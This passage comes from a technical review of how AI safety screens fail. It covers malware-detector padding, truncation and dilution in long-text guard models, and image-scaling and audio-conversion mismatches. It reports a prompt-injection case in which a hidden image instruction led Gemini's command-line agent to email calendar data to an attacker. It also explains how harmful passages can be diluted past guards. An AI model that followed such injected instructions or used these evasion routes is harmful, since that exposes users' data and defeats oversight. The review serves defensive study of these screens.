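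CrowdStrike tested a related method that compares pairs of files. For each training file $x$, the software makes a twin $x'$ with random text appended. The network's internal representations of the two, $h(x)$ and $h(x')$, should be the same, because the text doesn't change what the program does. Training therefore minimises

$$\text{classification error}+\lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how heavily a difference counts. This teaches the network to give less weight to features that appended text can change, such as file size.

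The trained networks caught significantly more files with random text appended than an ordinary network did, but setting $\lambda$ too high made them less accurate. The test didn't include text chosen to fool the network. CrowdStrike hoped the method would also work for other additions, such as unused sections, but the software that extracts features couldn't parse some of the altered files. CrowdStrike used public data and features, so the results don't describe the company's own products.

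### A certificate measured in features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a different kind of certificate. Its detector describes each program with 2,381 numbers, such as counts of byte values and details of the program's sections. It makes 50 copies of this description and, in each copy, sets some groups of numbers to zero and adds random noise to others. It then classifies every copy and uses the majority result. The larger the majority, the larger the change the certificate covers. In a worked example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, and the certificate covers any change smaller than about 0.23.

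That figure is a distance between two lists of numbers and doesn't translate into a number of added bytes. Some features of this kind record a file's size, so appending a megabyte could change the list by far more than 0.23 unless the developers had rescaled it. The guarantee may also not hold, because its formula comes from work on classifiers that add noise to all their input numbers. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some and set others to zero, and they don't prove that the formula still applies.

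Their tests don't establish how well the detector resists real attacks. They used a program that rewrites malware without changing what it does, but even the undefended classifier caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, compared with 99.86% for the defended one. A large gap appeared only when the researchers also disturbed 40% of the feature groups directly, which reduced recall to 84.14% without the defence and 99.60% with it. The defended classifier had trained on similar disturbances, and an attacker would have to produce them by changing a working program.

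Giri and colleagues also tried a version of the defence on MalConv, using only the first 2 MB of each file. They corrupted up to 40% of the bytes, which would stop most programs from running. At that level, the undefended network labelled nearly every file malicious, so its errors were mainly false alarms rather than missed malware.

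## Long text inputs to AI systems

A guard model that screens long prompts is vulnerable to truncation and dilution. Raising its length limit reduces truncation but can make dilution worse, because the model then processes more harmless text along with any harmful passage.

### Truncation

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) tests Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as how urgent a message is. Laya shows what truncation does to a classifier, though it isn't a safety screen. The question, the answer options and the text share a limit of 512 tokens, which leaves room for at most about 400 words of text. The software drops the end of any longer text.

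The researchers took short passages with known answers and placed them at different points in long documents made of unrelated sentences. When the passage lay beyond the limit, Laya answered correctly 26.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for random guessing and 35.6% for always choosing each question's most common answer.

Laya's confidence averaged 0.57 whether or not the software had cut off the passage, because the model calculates confidence from the shortened text alone. A version trained on long documents was more confident and potentially more misleading. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, 18% were wrong when the model had read the passage and 65% were wrong when the software had cut it off. An operator who tested this threshold only on short texts would not discover the higher error rate.

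The software flags every text it shortens, but the flag doesn't show whether the missing part mattered. In two-thirds of the flagged documents, the whole passage was still within the limit, though that share depends on how the researchers built the documents. They recommend rereading a flagged text with a larger limit or in windows, rather than rejecting it. They also recommend counting how many real inputs exceed the limit, since ordinary tests may include none. The longest text in their original test data had only 312 tokens.

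Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens improved the released model's accuracy by only 6.2 percentage points. Even when the passage fit within the limit, the model's accuracy fell from 60.5% when the passage opened the document to 38.4% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate came first. The version trained on long documents gained 21.6 points from the larger limit, but the training made no difference when the passage was cut off.

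These figures come from one model family and 177 passages in artificial documents. The effect of the cut follows from how the software works, so it should apply elsewhere, but real documents may distract a model more or less than these did.

Removing the limit helped kNNGuard, a guard that needs no training, even less. It compares each input in two ways with 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable examples and bases its score on the closest matches. One comparison uses a language model's activations at the last token of the input. The other uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, from a small separate model that reads only the first 256 tokens.

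Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard on two tasks, one of which was to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage. Each input for that task gave the passage first, then the question and the answer. The 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in 61% to 66% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, and in every input over 1,000 tokens.

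Ronchetti reports AUROC, the probability that a screen scores a randomly chosen bad input higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1. On the long inputs, the embedding comparison scored 0.48. The small model had truncated these inputs and removed the answer, but replacing it with a model that could read the entire input left the score at 0.48. The comparison was hardly better on short inputs that had always fit within the small model's limit. Ronchetti concludes that embeddings of this kind are too coarse to show whether an answer contradicts its source.

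The other task was to recognise harmful prompts, and here truncation did little damage. With suitable reference examples, the 256-token comparison scored 0.89 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, while the model given the full text scored 0.85. The harmful prompts in this test were about harmful subjects throughout, so any 256-token stretch was enough to identify them. A benchmark like this can make a truncating screen look safe because it doesn't include prompts whose only harmful passage comes after the limit.

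### Dilution in 13 guard models

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured how well 13 open guard models find a short harmful passage in a long text. Two of the models each have a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 configurations. The researchers took passages that public safety benchmarks label harmful or harmless and surrounded them with Wikipedia text to make texts of about 250 to 32,000 words. The added text is harmless, so the correct verdict depends only on the passage. The 30,400 test texts included prompts to AI systems and responses from them.

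| Length in words | Harmful texts caught, mean | Lowest and highest configuration | Harmless texts passed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 73.1% | 41% to 92% | 86.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.8% | 22% to 89% | 87.5% |
| 4,000 | 43.8% | 7% to 87% | 85.8% |
| 16,000 | 31.2% | 0% to 79% | 87.3% |
| 32,000 | 23.0% | 0% to 69% | 88.0% |

Mean recall fell by 50.1 points between the shortest and longest texts, but the drop varied widely among guards, from 14.8 to 86.3 points. In three configurations, recall rose between some lengths, although Chen and colleagues write that it declined steadily in all of them. One went from 17% at 4,000 words to 25% at 32,000. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard's recall will be at least as high on shorter texts as on longer ones.

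On average, the guards passed almost the same share of harmless texts at every length. The paper reports an overall fall of 1.3 points, but its table shows a rise of 1.3. Individual configurations varied much more. Eleven passed more harmless texts as length increased, as one would expect if they were flagging less of everything, while the other four passed fewer, by up to 32 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute those four declines to replies that their software couldn't interpret as a verdict. At 32,000 words, the four configurations gave such replies for 6.5% to 39.7% of texts. The researchers counted each one as an error, so a harmful text with an unreadable verdict counted as missed. An operator who treated unreadable replies as a sign of harmful text would catch some of these texts but would also get more false alarms.

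Recall also fell when the surrounding text came from sources other than Wikipedia. In a smaller test of six guards, it fell by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text. Recall was generally lower when the passage was in the middle of a text than when it was at the beginning or end, so a test that always puts the passage first could overstate how well a guard works.

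Longer texts contain a smaller share of harmful content, but length itself might also cause problems, for example if a text exceeds what the guard was built to handle. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the required length, so these texts were just as long but contained nothing harmless.

With each of the 13 models counted once, recall on the repeated passages fell 17.9 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%. It fell 50.9 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%, when harmless text surrounded a single passage. Dilution therefore seems to cause most of the decline, though roughly a third of it could come from length alone. This split is approximate because a text made of hundreds of identical passages is also unusual in other ways.

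Recall also rose with the harmful passage's share of the prompt. The guards caught 73.7% of harmful prompts when the passage made up at least half of the prompt, but only 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

### How harmless text changes the verdict

Most guard models are language models, which use a mechanism called *attention* to combine information from different parts of a text. When the model processes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A guard's verdict depends on the weights at the last token of its input. Adding harmless tokens can therefore leave less weight for the harmful ones.

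For a simplified example, suppose a harmful passage has $m$ tokens, there are $n$ harmless tokens, and each harmful token gets $r$ times as much weight as a harmless one. The passage's share of the attention is

$$A=\frac{mr}{mr+n}.$$

If a harmful passage has 50 tokens and the model always gives each one 20 times as much weight as a harmless token, the passage gets 83% of the attention when there are 200 harmless tokens, but only 2.4% when there are 40,000.

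Chen and colleagues measured the real attention weights in six guards. The passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words. The drop was much smaller than in the example, so the guards still picked out the passage fairly well. But the attention it lost went to the added text. When the passage filled the whole text, its share didn't fall.

Reduced attention can change a guard's verdict by changing its final scores. A guard calculates scores for "unsafe" and "safe" and gives the verdict with the higher score. As harmless text was added to harmful texts, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank, and several guards ended up labelling many of the texts "safe". Attention, lead and recall tended to fall together even after the researchers controlled for length, but this is a correlation, and something else could have caused all three to fall.

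Two experiments test the explanation more directly. On texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guards caught 47.8% of harmful texts. They caught 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, but 24.0% when the researchers kept an equal amount of harmless text instead. Shortening the input therefore helped only if the harmful passage remained.

In the other experiment, they increased attention to the passage in selected *attention heads*. A language model has many heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights, and the top 5% accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention the passage received. Multiplying the passage's weight by eight in selected heads raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in random heads did not help. This supports the explanation, but 6.4 points is a small part of the loss.

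### Overlapping windows

A guard can avoid both truncation and much of the dilution by scoring a long text in windows. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a version in which the windows overlap, so that a passage on the boundary of one window appears whole in the next. If the text has $L$ tokens, each window has $W$, and each starts $S$ tokens after the last, the number of windows is

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{L-W}{S}\right\rceil+1.$$

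The brackets mean rounding up. HaloGuard's developers give the example of a 10,000-token input with windows of 4,096 tokens and a step, or *stride*, of 2,048. The guard then runs about four times instead of once. With these settings, any passage of up to 2,048 tokens falls entirely within at least one window.

HaloGuard combines the results with the any-window rule, so one flagged window is enough, unlike in the chunk voting used on malware.

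The developers say this method catches harmful content that truncation would miss, but their benchmark results include no test of windowing on long inputs. The claim is plausible, since a guard can't flag text it never receives. They also say the method catches requests spread so widely that each region looks safe. That is harder to accept, because the guard classifies each window separately and the any-window rule doesn't combine weak signs from several windows.

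Even a window of 4,096 tokens can be long enough to cause dilution. It holds about 3,000 words of ordinary English, and the guards that Chen and colleagues tested had lost much of their recall by 4,000 words. HaloGuard wasn't among them, but its training examples had at most 1,200 tokens. Shorter windows would reduce dilution, but the guard would have to run more times. The developers intend windowing mainly for checks that run in the background, because running the guard several times would delay the chatbot's answer.

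### The cost of the any-window rule

Every window is another chance for a false alarm. If the false positive rate for one window is $p$ and the errors are independent, the rate for a harmless text with $n$ windows is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A rate of 0.1% per window looks very low. Over 100 independent windows, it becomes

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%.$$

With HaloGuard's example settings, 100 windows would cover a text of about 207,000 tokens. The operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% per window to keep the rate for the whole text at 0.1%. Reaching that rate would usually require raising the threshold, which lowers recall.

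Windows from the same document aren't fully independent, because neighbouring windows share text and a chemistry textbook, for example, may trigger the guard in many places. If false alarms cluster this way, they affect fewer documents than the formula predicts, but people who work on sensitive subjects get most of them.

Screening a text in separate windows can also miss meaning that depends on the whole text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) notes this drawback for checking one sentence at a time.

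In Ronchetti's tests, windows helped with one task but not the other. Reading the model's activations every 256 tokens raised the AUROC of kNNGuard's activation comparison from 0.72 to 0.83 on long inputs when the task was to recognise harmful prompts. When the task was to check an answer against a passage, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.56, though the margins of error overlap. The answer came at the end of the input, so the model had not yet processed it at the earlier reading points and could not compare it with the passage.

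Ronchetti averaged the scores of the two highest-scoring windows instead of using a strict any-window rule. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd result, and on harmful prompts it did slightly better than using the highest score alone, with an AUROC of 0.828 compared with 0.815. However, it also weakens the effect of a short harmful passage if it appears in only one window.

Laya also did better when Khan and T had it read documents in overlapping windows of 312 tokens and used its most confident answer. Accuracy rose from 28% to 40%, compared with 33% when the model read up to 2,048 tokens at once. The windows required 6 to 11 runs per document. Khan and T think the improvement came from giving the model less distracting text at a time, since its confidence did not indicate which window held the passage.

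### Two mitigations for existing guards

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that don't require retraining a guard model. *Chunked detection* cuts a text into windows of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if any window is flagged. *Attention-head sharpening* leaves the text whole and changes how selected heads distribute attention.

A head calculates a raw score $z_j$ for each token $j$ and converts the scores to weights:

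$$a_j=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Lowering it increases the differences between weights. At 0.5, a token that had 20 times another token's weight gets $20^2=400$ times as much. In the earlier example with 40,000 harmless tokens, the harmful passage's share would rise from 2.4% to 33%. This works without first locating the passage, because the selected heads already give it more weight.

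Both remedies use a table to choose their settings according to the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. Chen and colleagues built the table with one part of their data and tested it on another. The system first runs the guard normally and applies the remedy only if the guard finds nothing harmful. The main results for six guards were:

| | No remedy | Chunked detection | Attention sharpening |
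|---|---|---|---|
| F1, out of 100 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed, 250-word texts | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens processed, 32,000-word texts | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

Chunked detection improved results more than attention sharpening but required more processing. At 32,000 words, it nearly doubled the F1 score, from 40.2 to 79.4. Across five sets of long texts, including two of attacks from earlier research, chunked detection raised the main score by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. Gains for individual guards ranged from almost nothing to 40 points with chunked detection and from 1.3 to 28.1 points with sharpening. Two guards that already handled long text fairly well gained less than 2 points from either method. An operator should therefore test a guard on long inputs before adding extra processing.

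Attention sharpening requires access to the guard's internal calculations, so it works only with models whose weights are available. Chunked detection works with almost any guard, including one available only as an online service.

False alarms from chunked detection grew with the number of windows, as the formula predicts. With 512-word windows, the guards wrongly flagged 14.2% of harmless texts that fit in one window and 34.9% of those that needed 64. With 64-word windows, the rate reached 75.5% for texts split into 512 windows. These rates are high partly because researchers had chosen some of the benchmark passages for being harmless but looking suspicious.

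If all 64 windows had an independent 14.2% risk of being flagged, nearly every text would have been flagged. The rate rose only to 34.9%, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.4% for each added window. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had removed any Wikipedia text that guards in their filtering set marked unsafe. Real documents don't go through such a filter, so chunked detection could cause more false alarms in practice than it did in these tests.

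### Probes trained on short text

Activation probes have the same problem at much greater lengths. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini on requests combined with large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and they built the harmful ones in a similar way. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts because training on long ones took a lot of computation.

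| How the probe combines token scores | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, using attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single-token scores, five versions | 0% to 1.7% | 1.9% to 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

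Both averaging probes raised very few false alarms because they flagged almost nothing. An operator who measured only false alarms would have thought the probes were excellent. Tests on short prompts wouldn't have revealed the failure either, because the same two probes missed only 13.7% and 10.0% of short attacks.

Using only the highest scores largely solved the problem of missed attacks, but it worked like an any-window rule with one-token windows. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, some are likely to score unusually high, and these could exceed a threshold the researchers had set using short prompts. Averaging over 10 tokens reduces the effect of an isolated high score, and the window is short enough that harmless text does little to dilute a harmful passage.

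Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for texts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out. The 10-token windows achieved a similar result on long inputs at lower cost. However, the same probe missed 42.5% of short attacks that another AI model had rewritten as part of a story.

Developers who train on long inputs need harmless examples that match the harmful ones in length. Otherwise a classifier may learn to recognise length instead of harm. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar shortcut in probes for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They built a simple classifier that used only the lengths of texts and their position in the conversation,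 and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test.

Probes trained in the standard way also did well on that test. But when Kale and Vishwanath removed the injected instructions and left the rest of each conversation unchanged, the probes still flagged a median of 80% of cases. This fell to 17% when the training data also included matching harmless conversations and harmless text in the same format. In applications the probes hadn't seen during training, false alarms fell from 70% to 6%, but the probes also caught fewer plainly worded attacks at the default threshold, down from 95% to 58%.

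## Images and audio converted before the check

Text usually reaches a guard model in its original words, even when the end is cut off, but software often shrinks images or simplifies audio first. Different programs do this differently, so the guard model and the system it protects can receive different content from the same file.

### How shrinking changes a picture

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as a number or, for colour, three numbers. *Resampling* means working out the values for a grid of a different size. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between black (0) and white (255), and a program has to shrink it to a quarter of its length:

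| Method | Values for the row 0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every fourth pixel, from the first | 0, 0 | Solid black |
| Keep every fourth pixel, from the second | 255, 255 | Solid white |
| Average each group of four | 127.5, 127.5 | Grey |

No program made a mistake here, yet one striped row became black, white or grey. The solid black and solid white rows are examples of *aliasing*, a false pattern that appears when a program takes too few samples. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the minimum. If the finest repeating detail has frequency $f_{\max}$, the sampling rate must satisfy

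$$f_{\text{sample}}\ge 2f_{\max}.$$

The stripes repeat every two pixels, so capturing them takes one sample per pixel. Keeping every fourth pixel provides only a quarter of the samples needed. Averaging also loses the stripes, but the resulting grey does reflect the row's equal mix of black and white.

Aliasing usually does nothing worse than put wavy bands on a photo of a striped shirt, but someone can use it to make an image that looks like one thing at full size and another after a particular program shrinks it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows a photo of a sloth that turns into a shark when shrunk.

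Lohn credits Xiao and others with discovering the problem in 2017. Their 2019 paper, *Seeing is Not Believing*, reported that such images caused obvious errors in commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers did this without knowing which resizing method each service used or what size it shrank images to, so keeping those details secret gave little protection.

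### Which resizers use the whole picture

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to the resizer. They read the source code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow's built-in imaging library, which were all popular in machine learning. All three calculate each pixel of the small picture from an area of the large one. If those areas are small and far apart, the pixels between them don't affect the result.

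Let $\beta$ be the factor by which each side of the picture shrinks, and $\sigma$ the width in pixels of the area the program uses. For a square picture, the share of the original pixels that can affect the result is at most

$$r=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

A value above 1 means that the areas overlap. A picture that shrinks from 2,240 pixels on each side to 224, a common input size for image classifiers, has $\beta=10$:

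| Method | Width of the area | Pixels that can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | 1 | At most 1% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | At most 4% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | At most 16% |
| Area averaging | 10 | 100% |

Bilinear resizing was the default in all three machine-learning frameworks that Quiring and colleagues examined. OpenCV and TensorFlow computed each new pixel from a fixed-width area of the original picture, while Pillow widened that area as the picture shrank further. Two systems that use "bilinear" resizing can therefore produce different pictures, and an operator can't tell from the method's name whether it is safe.

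According to Quiring and colleagues, an ideal resizer uses every pixel and gives each the same weight. Area averaging does both, and all three libraries offered it, but it takes longer and can blur details that a classifier needs.

Area averaging and Pillow's wider resizing methods protected the classifier from images prepared for a fixed-width resizer. The altered pixels affected the result too little to make the classifier label the image as the substituted picture, but they sometimes made it mislabel the original.

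An attacker who knows which resizer a system uses can tailor images to it, so Quiring and colleagues also tested whether a classifier recognised the substituted picture in such images and whether any of 36 volunteers noticed it at full size. With the fixed-width methods, the volunteers missed most of the altered images once each side shrank by a factor of more than five, but they always noticed with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. The classifier still recognised the substituted picture in most cases. It did so every time in tests designed to defeat area averaging, but those images had lost most of their original content.

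Against images made specifically for them, the safer resizers therefore help only if a person or another program examines the original.

A second defence repairs the picture before shrinking it. The software finds the pixels the resizer will use and replaces each with the median, or middle value, of its neighbours, which a few extreme values barely affect. The repair restored the original classification of at least 99.6% of the altered images, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. When the researchers adapted their images to defeat it, they had to change so many pixels that the volunteers noticed in the vast majority of cases. The repair takes longer the more the picture is shrunk, but in their tests it was almost ten times as fast as running the classifier.

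Defences against padding in malware have been much less successful. Quiring and colleagues attribute the success of their defence to the simplicity of resizing, which follows a fixed formula that researchers can analyse completely. A neural network's response to added content is far harder to predict. However, their tests covered only photographs and one image classifier, and used library versions from 2020 or earlier.

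### One file and two classifiers

Lohn tested two classifiers that shrink the same file to different sizes: Inception to 299 pixels on each side, and VGG to 224. Lohn altered 1,000 images to reveal a second picture when shrunk to 299 pixels, then repeated the test with *antialiasing*, a setting that makes the resizer blend many more pixels.

| What the classifier identified correctly | Inception, 299 pixels | VGG, 224 pixels |
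|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 86.9% | 71.3% |
| Visible picture in altered images | 0.2% | 34.3% |
| Hidden picture in altered images | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Visible picture, with antialiasing | 82.1% | 67.7% |
| Hidden picture, with antialiasing | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If VGG were the screen and Inception the target, the target would have acted on the hidden picture in most cases. The screen would never have identified it, because the picture was barely present in the version the screen received. Lohn also made a single image that a person and the two classifiers each identify as something different.

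Antialiasing lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two percentage points. For large images it can also be orders of magnitude slower, which matters for a screen that has a fraction of a second to respond. Lohn concludes that antialiasing completely removes the threat, "at least as posed in the current work", but didn't design any images to defeat it. The tests by Quiring and colleagues are stronger evidence because they included attackers who knew about the defence.

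In 2020, TensorFlow and OpenCV left antialiasing off by default. Lohn also describes an image-loading package for PyTorch, another machine-learning framework, that relied on Pillow. A faster alternative used OpenCV, which was vulnerable by default. A developer who switched packages for speed could reintroduce the weakness without changing the model or the screening check.

Software can also look for signs of tampering. According to Lohn, the altered pixels form a regular pattern that is hard to see in the picture but stands out in an analysis of its frequencies. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection when the whole shrunken picture has changed, even if the attacker adapts to the detector. It also reports strong results when only small parts have changed.

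The 2020 paper argued that detection alone isn't enough, because the system must then decide what to do with the images it rejects. This objection is weaker for a screen that already blocks some inputs and sends others to a reviewer.

### Production AI systems in 2025

Early image classifiers accepted only one image size, so every system had to resize its inputs. Newer models accept more sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, showed that this step could turn a harmless-looking image into one with readable instructions for an AI model.

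The demonstrations covered Gemini's web interface, programming interface and command-line tool, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. They also covered Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, and Genspark, another company's AI product. In each case, the weakness was between the upload and the model. Trail of Bits expected other products to have it too.

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave an image to Gemini's command-line tool, which could also act through a connected automation service. Shrinking the image revealed instructions to the model that the user had not seen. The AI agent followed this prompt injection and emailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. The theft also depended on a configuration that approved every action by the connected service without asking the user.

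The command-line tool offered no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so even a careful user would have checked a version the model never received.

Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid shrinking images and instead limit the dimensions of uploads. This is the simplest way to close the gap, though people with large photos have to shrink them first. If a system must convert an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. A preview is less useful when an agent collects images from emails or web pages on its own, because there may be no one to see it.

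According to Trail of Bits, the strongest defence doesn't depend on images. It prevents text inside a picture from starting a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a talk on the same research at the Black Hat Europe security conference, also mentions the "action selector" pattern, in which an agent can only choose from a fixed set of actions. Both measures would limit the damage from any prompt injection, including one that a screening system reads correctly but misclassifies. They would also interrupt users more often and reduce the number of tasks an agent can do alone.

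Earlier research by Quiring and colleagues recommends area averaging, while Trail of Bits argues that looking for the least vulnerable resizing method isn't a robust approach, since the problem extends beyond the three common methods it studied. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Trail of Bits presents no test in which area averaging failed, and Quiring and colleagues found that it defeats images prepared for other resizers. Images prepared for area averaging itself still fooled the classifier, although the tampering was plain to see. A user who inspects the original image could spot it, but that does little to protect an agent that works unattended. Choosing a better resizer is still worthwhile where a system has to shrink images, but it can't replace a limit on what the agent may do.

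### What happens to a recording

Digital audio is a series of measurements of a sound wave, so the rule for stripes also applies here. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. At 2,000 samples per second, the limit is 1,000 hertz, which leaves out much of what distinguishes one consonant from another.

According to Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, Gemini as of April 2025 reduced audio to "a 16 Kbps data resolution", combined all channels into one, and represented each second of sound as 32 tokens. A prompt could include up to 9.5 hours of audio, or about 1.09 million tokens.

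The figure of 16 kilobits per second gives the amount of data but doesn't determine the number of samples. In *About gemini audio input*, a thread on Google's developer forum, woodstick asked whether it meant 8-bit samples taken 2,000 times a second, which would come to 16,000 bits. The reply confirmed that Gemini merges channels but didn't give the sampling rate. A rate of 2,000 samples a second is unlikely, because it can't capture frequencies above 1,000 hertz. Much birdsong is higher than that, and Google gives birdsong as an example of a sound that Gemini can understand. Still, a developer couldn't have used Google's description to give a separate screen exactly the same audio as Gemini.

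A recording such as a customer service call may have the customer on one channel and the employee on the other. Gemini receives the two channels merged, but a screen that reads only the first channel would check only one speaker.

Speech software may also trim silence, which saves processing time but can remove words if the software mistakes a quiet voice for silence. It may cut recordings into fixed-length segments, and a cut can fall in the middle of a word. If a screen and its target trim or cut at different points, they can end up with slightly different speech. These differences result from how conversion works and aren't by themselves evidence that anyone has used them to evade a screen.

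There is much less public evidence of deliberate misuse of audio conversion than of image resizing. In 2025, Trail of Bits listed voice AI as a subject for future research. The abstract for the Black Hat Europe talk lists audio transformations as a topic but gives no results for them.

### Screening a transcript or the sound

The most familiar way to screen speech is to transcribe it and give the text to an ordinary guard model. This lets developers use existing guards, and a human reviewer can read a transcript much faster than listen to the recording.

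Whether checking a transcript is enough depends on the model that receives the input. Some voice assistants transcribe the user's speech and pass only the text to a language model. In that case, checking the transcript misses nothing the model receives, provided that the check and the model use the same transcript. Other models process the sound directly and can respond to things that a transcript leaves out.

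| | Transcript | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Kept, with some errors | Kept, though the screen has to recognise them |
| Tone, such as sarcasm or distress | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Speaker's apparent age or identity | Lost unless someone mentions it | Kept |
| Gunfire, screams or breaking glass | Usually lost | Kept |
| Review by a person | Quick | As long as the recording |

Transcription can also create a mismatch, as can two parsers that interpret the same file differently. A transcription program may write "ice cream" where the target model recognises "I scream". A screen that relies on the transcript then checks different words from those the target model recognises.

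A minute of speech at about 150 words a minute becomes roughly 200 text tokens when transcribed, while Gemini represented a minute of audio with 1,920 tokens. Not all of the extra tokens carry extra meaning, but they give the model far more than the words alone.

Long recordings raise the same problems as long text. At the same speaking rate, 9.5 hours of audio would produce a transcript of about 85,000 words. Open guard models had already lost most of their recall at 32,000 words, so a screen would need to split the transcript into windows, which causes extra false alarms.

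### Testing an audio guard

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a guard that checks both the sound and a transcript of the speech. One part scores the sound for cues such as gunfire, a child's voice or a public figure's voice. The other transcribes the speech and scores the text for risks such as fraud or misinformation. Because transcripts contain errors, the developers trained the text model partly on sentences they had converted to speech and back to text.

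Simple rules combine the two sets of scores. For example, a rule against fake statements by politicians could require that

$$s_{\text{public figure}}\ge\tau_1\quad\text{and}\quad c_{\text{misinformation}}\ge\tau_2,$$

where $s$ is a score for the sound, $c$ is a score for the words, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are thresholds. Operators can change a rule without retraining either model. They can also run only the part they need, such as the voice check for a service that clones voices.

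Requiring two signs misses more harmful clips but flags fewer harmless ones, the opposite of the any-window rule. If each part detects its sign in 90% of harmful clips and their errors are independent, the rule catches $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ of those clips. If each part also wrongly detects its sign in 5% of harmless clips, both do so in only 0.25%.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models instructed to act as guards. They tested them on AudioSafetyBench, their own collection of more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages, and on four test sets from other researchers. An answer counted as correct only if the guard was right about both the sound and the words, or about the sound alone for clips without speech.

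| Test set | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| AudioSafetyBench, realistic generated voices | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Average of the four outside sets | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.3% |

AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by an average of 25 percentage points on AudioSafetyBench, its developers' own test, and by four on the others. The smaller lead better indicates how the two would compare on unfamiliar audio. For AudioSafetyBench, the developers kept only harmful clips that transcript-only moderation had failed to flag. The test is therefore useful for studying what such moderation misses, but not for estimating how often it does so in ordinary use.

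Kang and colleagues found that the general models often recognised the harmful subject from the words but failed to identify the kind of voice. The test counts that as an error, although an operator who blocked the subject regardless of who was speaking would have stopped the clip. Gemini 3's 35.7% therefore doesn't mean that it would have let nearly two-thirds of harmful speech through. The main results measure accuracy, which combines missed harm and false alarms, so they don't show how many harmless recordings the guard would block.

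Some of AudioGuard's scores are hard to reconcile. On the realistic generated voices, it classifies both the sound and the words correctly 89.0% of the time, but its sound detector alone scores only 79.0%. The combined score can't be higher, because getting both right requires getting the sound right. For clips without speech, the two scores should be equal because only the sound counts, but they are 87.6% and 81.5%. The two sets of results may use different clips or measures. Until someone explains the difference, the exact size of AudioGuard's lead is uncertain.

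The reason for the design doesn't depend on those numbers. A transcript of a gunshot contains no words to classify, so a screen needs some access to the sound to detect the shot.

AudioGuard took an average of 1.4 seconds per clip, and Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds. AudioGuard ran on the researchers' own graphics processor, while the time for Gemini 3 included sending the clip to Google and waiting for an answer. The comparison therefore reflects what a user would experience more than how much computation each needs. Two of the open models were faster than AudioGuard but less accurate. Even 1.4 seconds is a noticeable pause in a spoken conversation and 14 times the limit Persona Guardrail sets for text.

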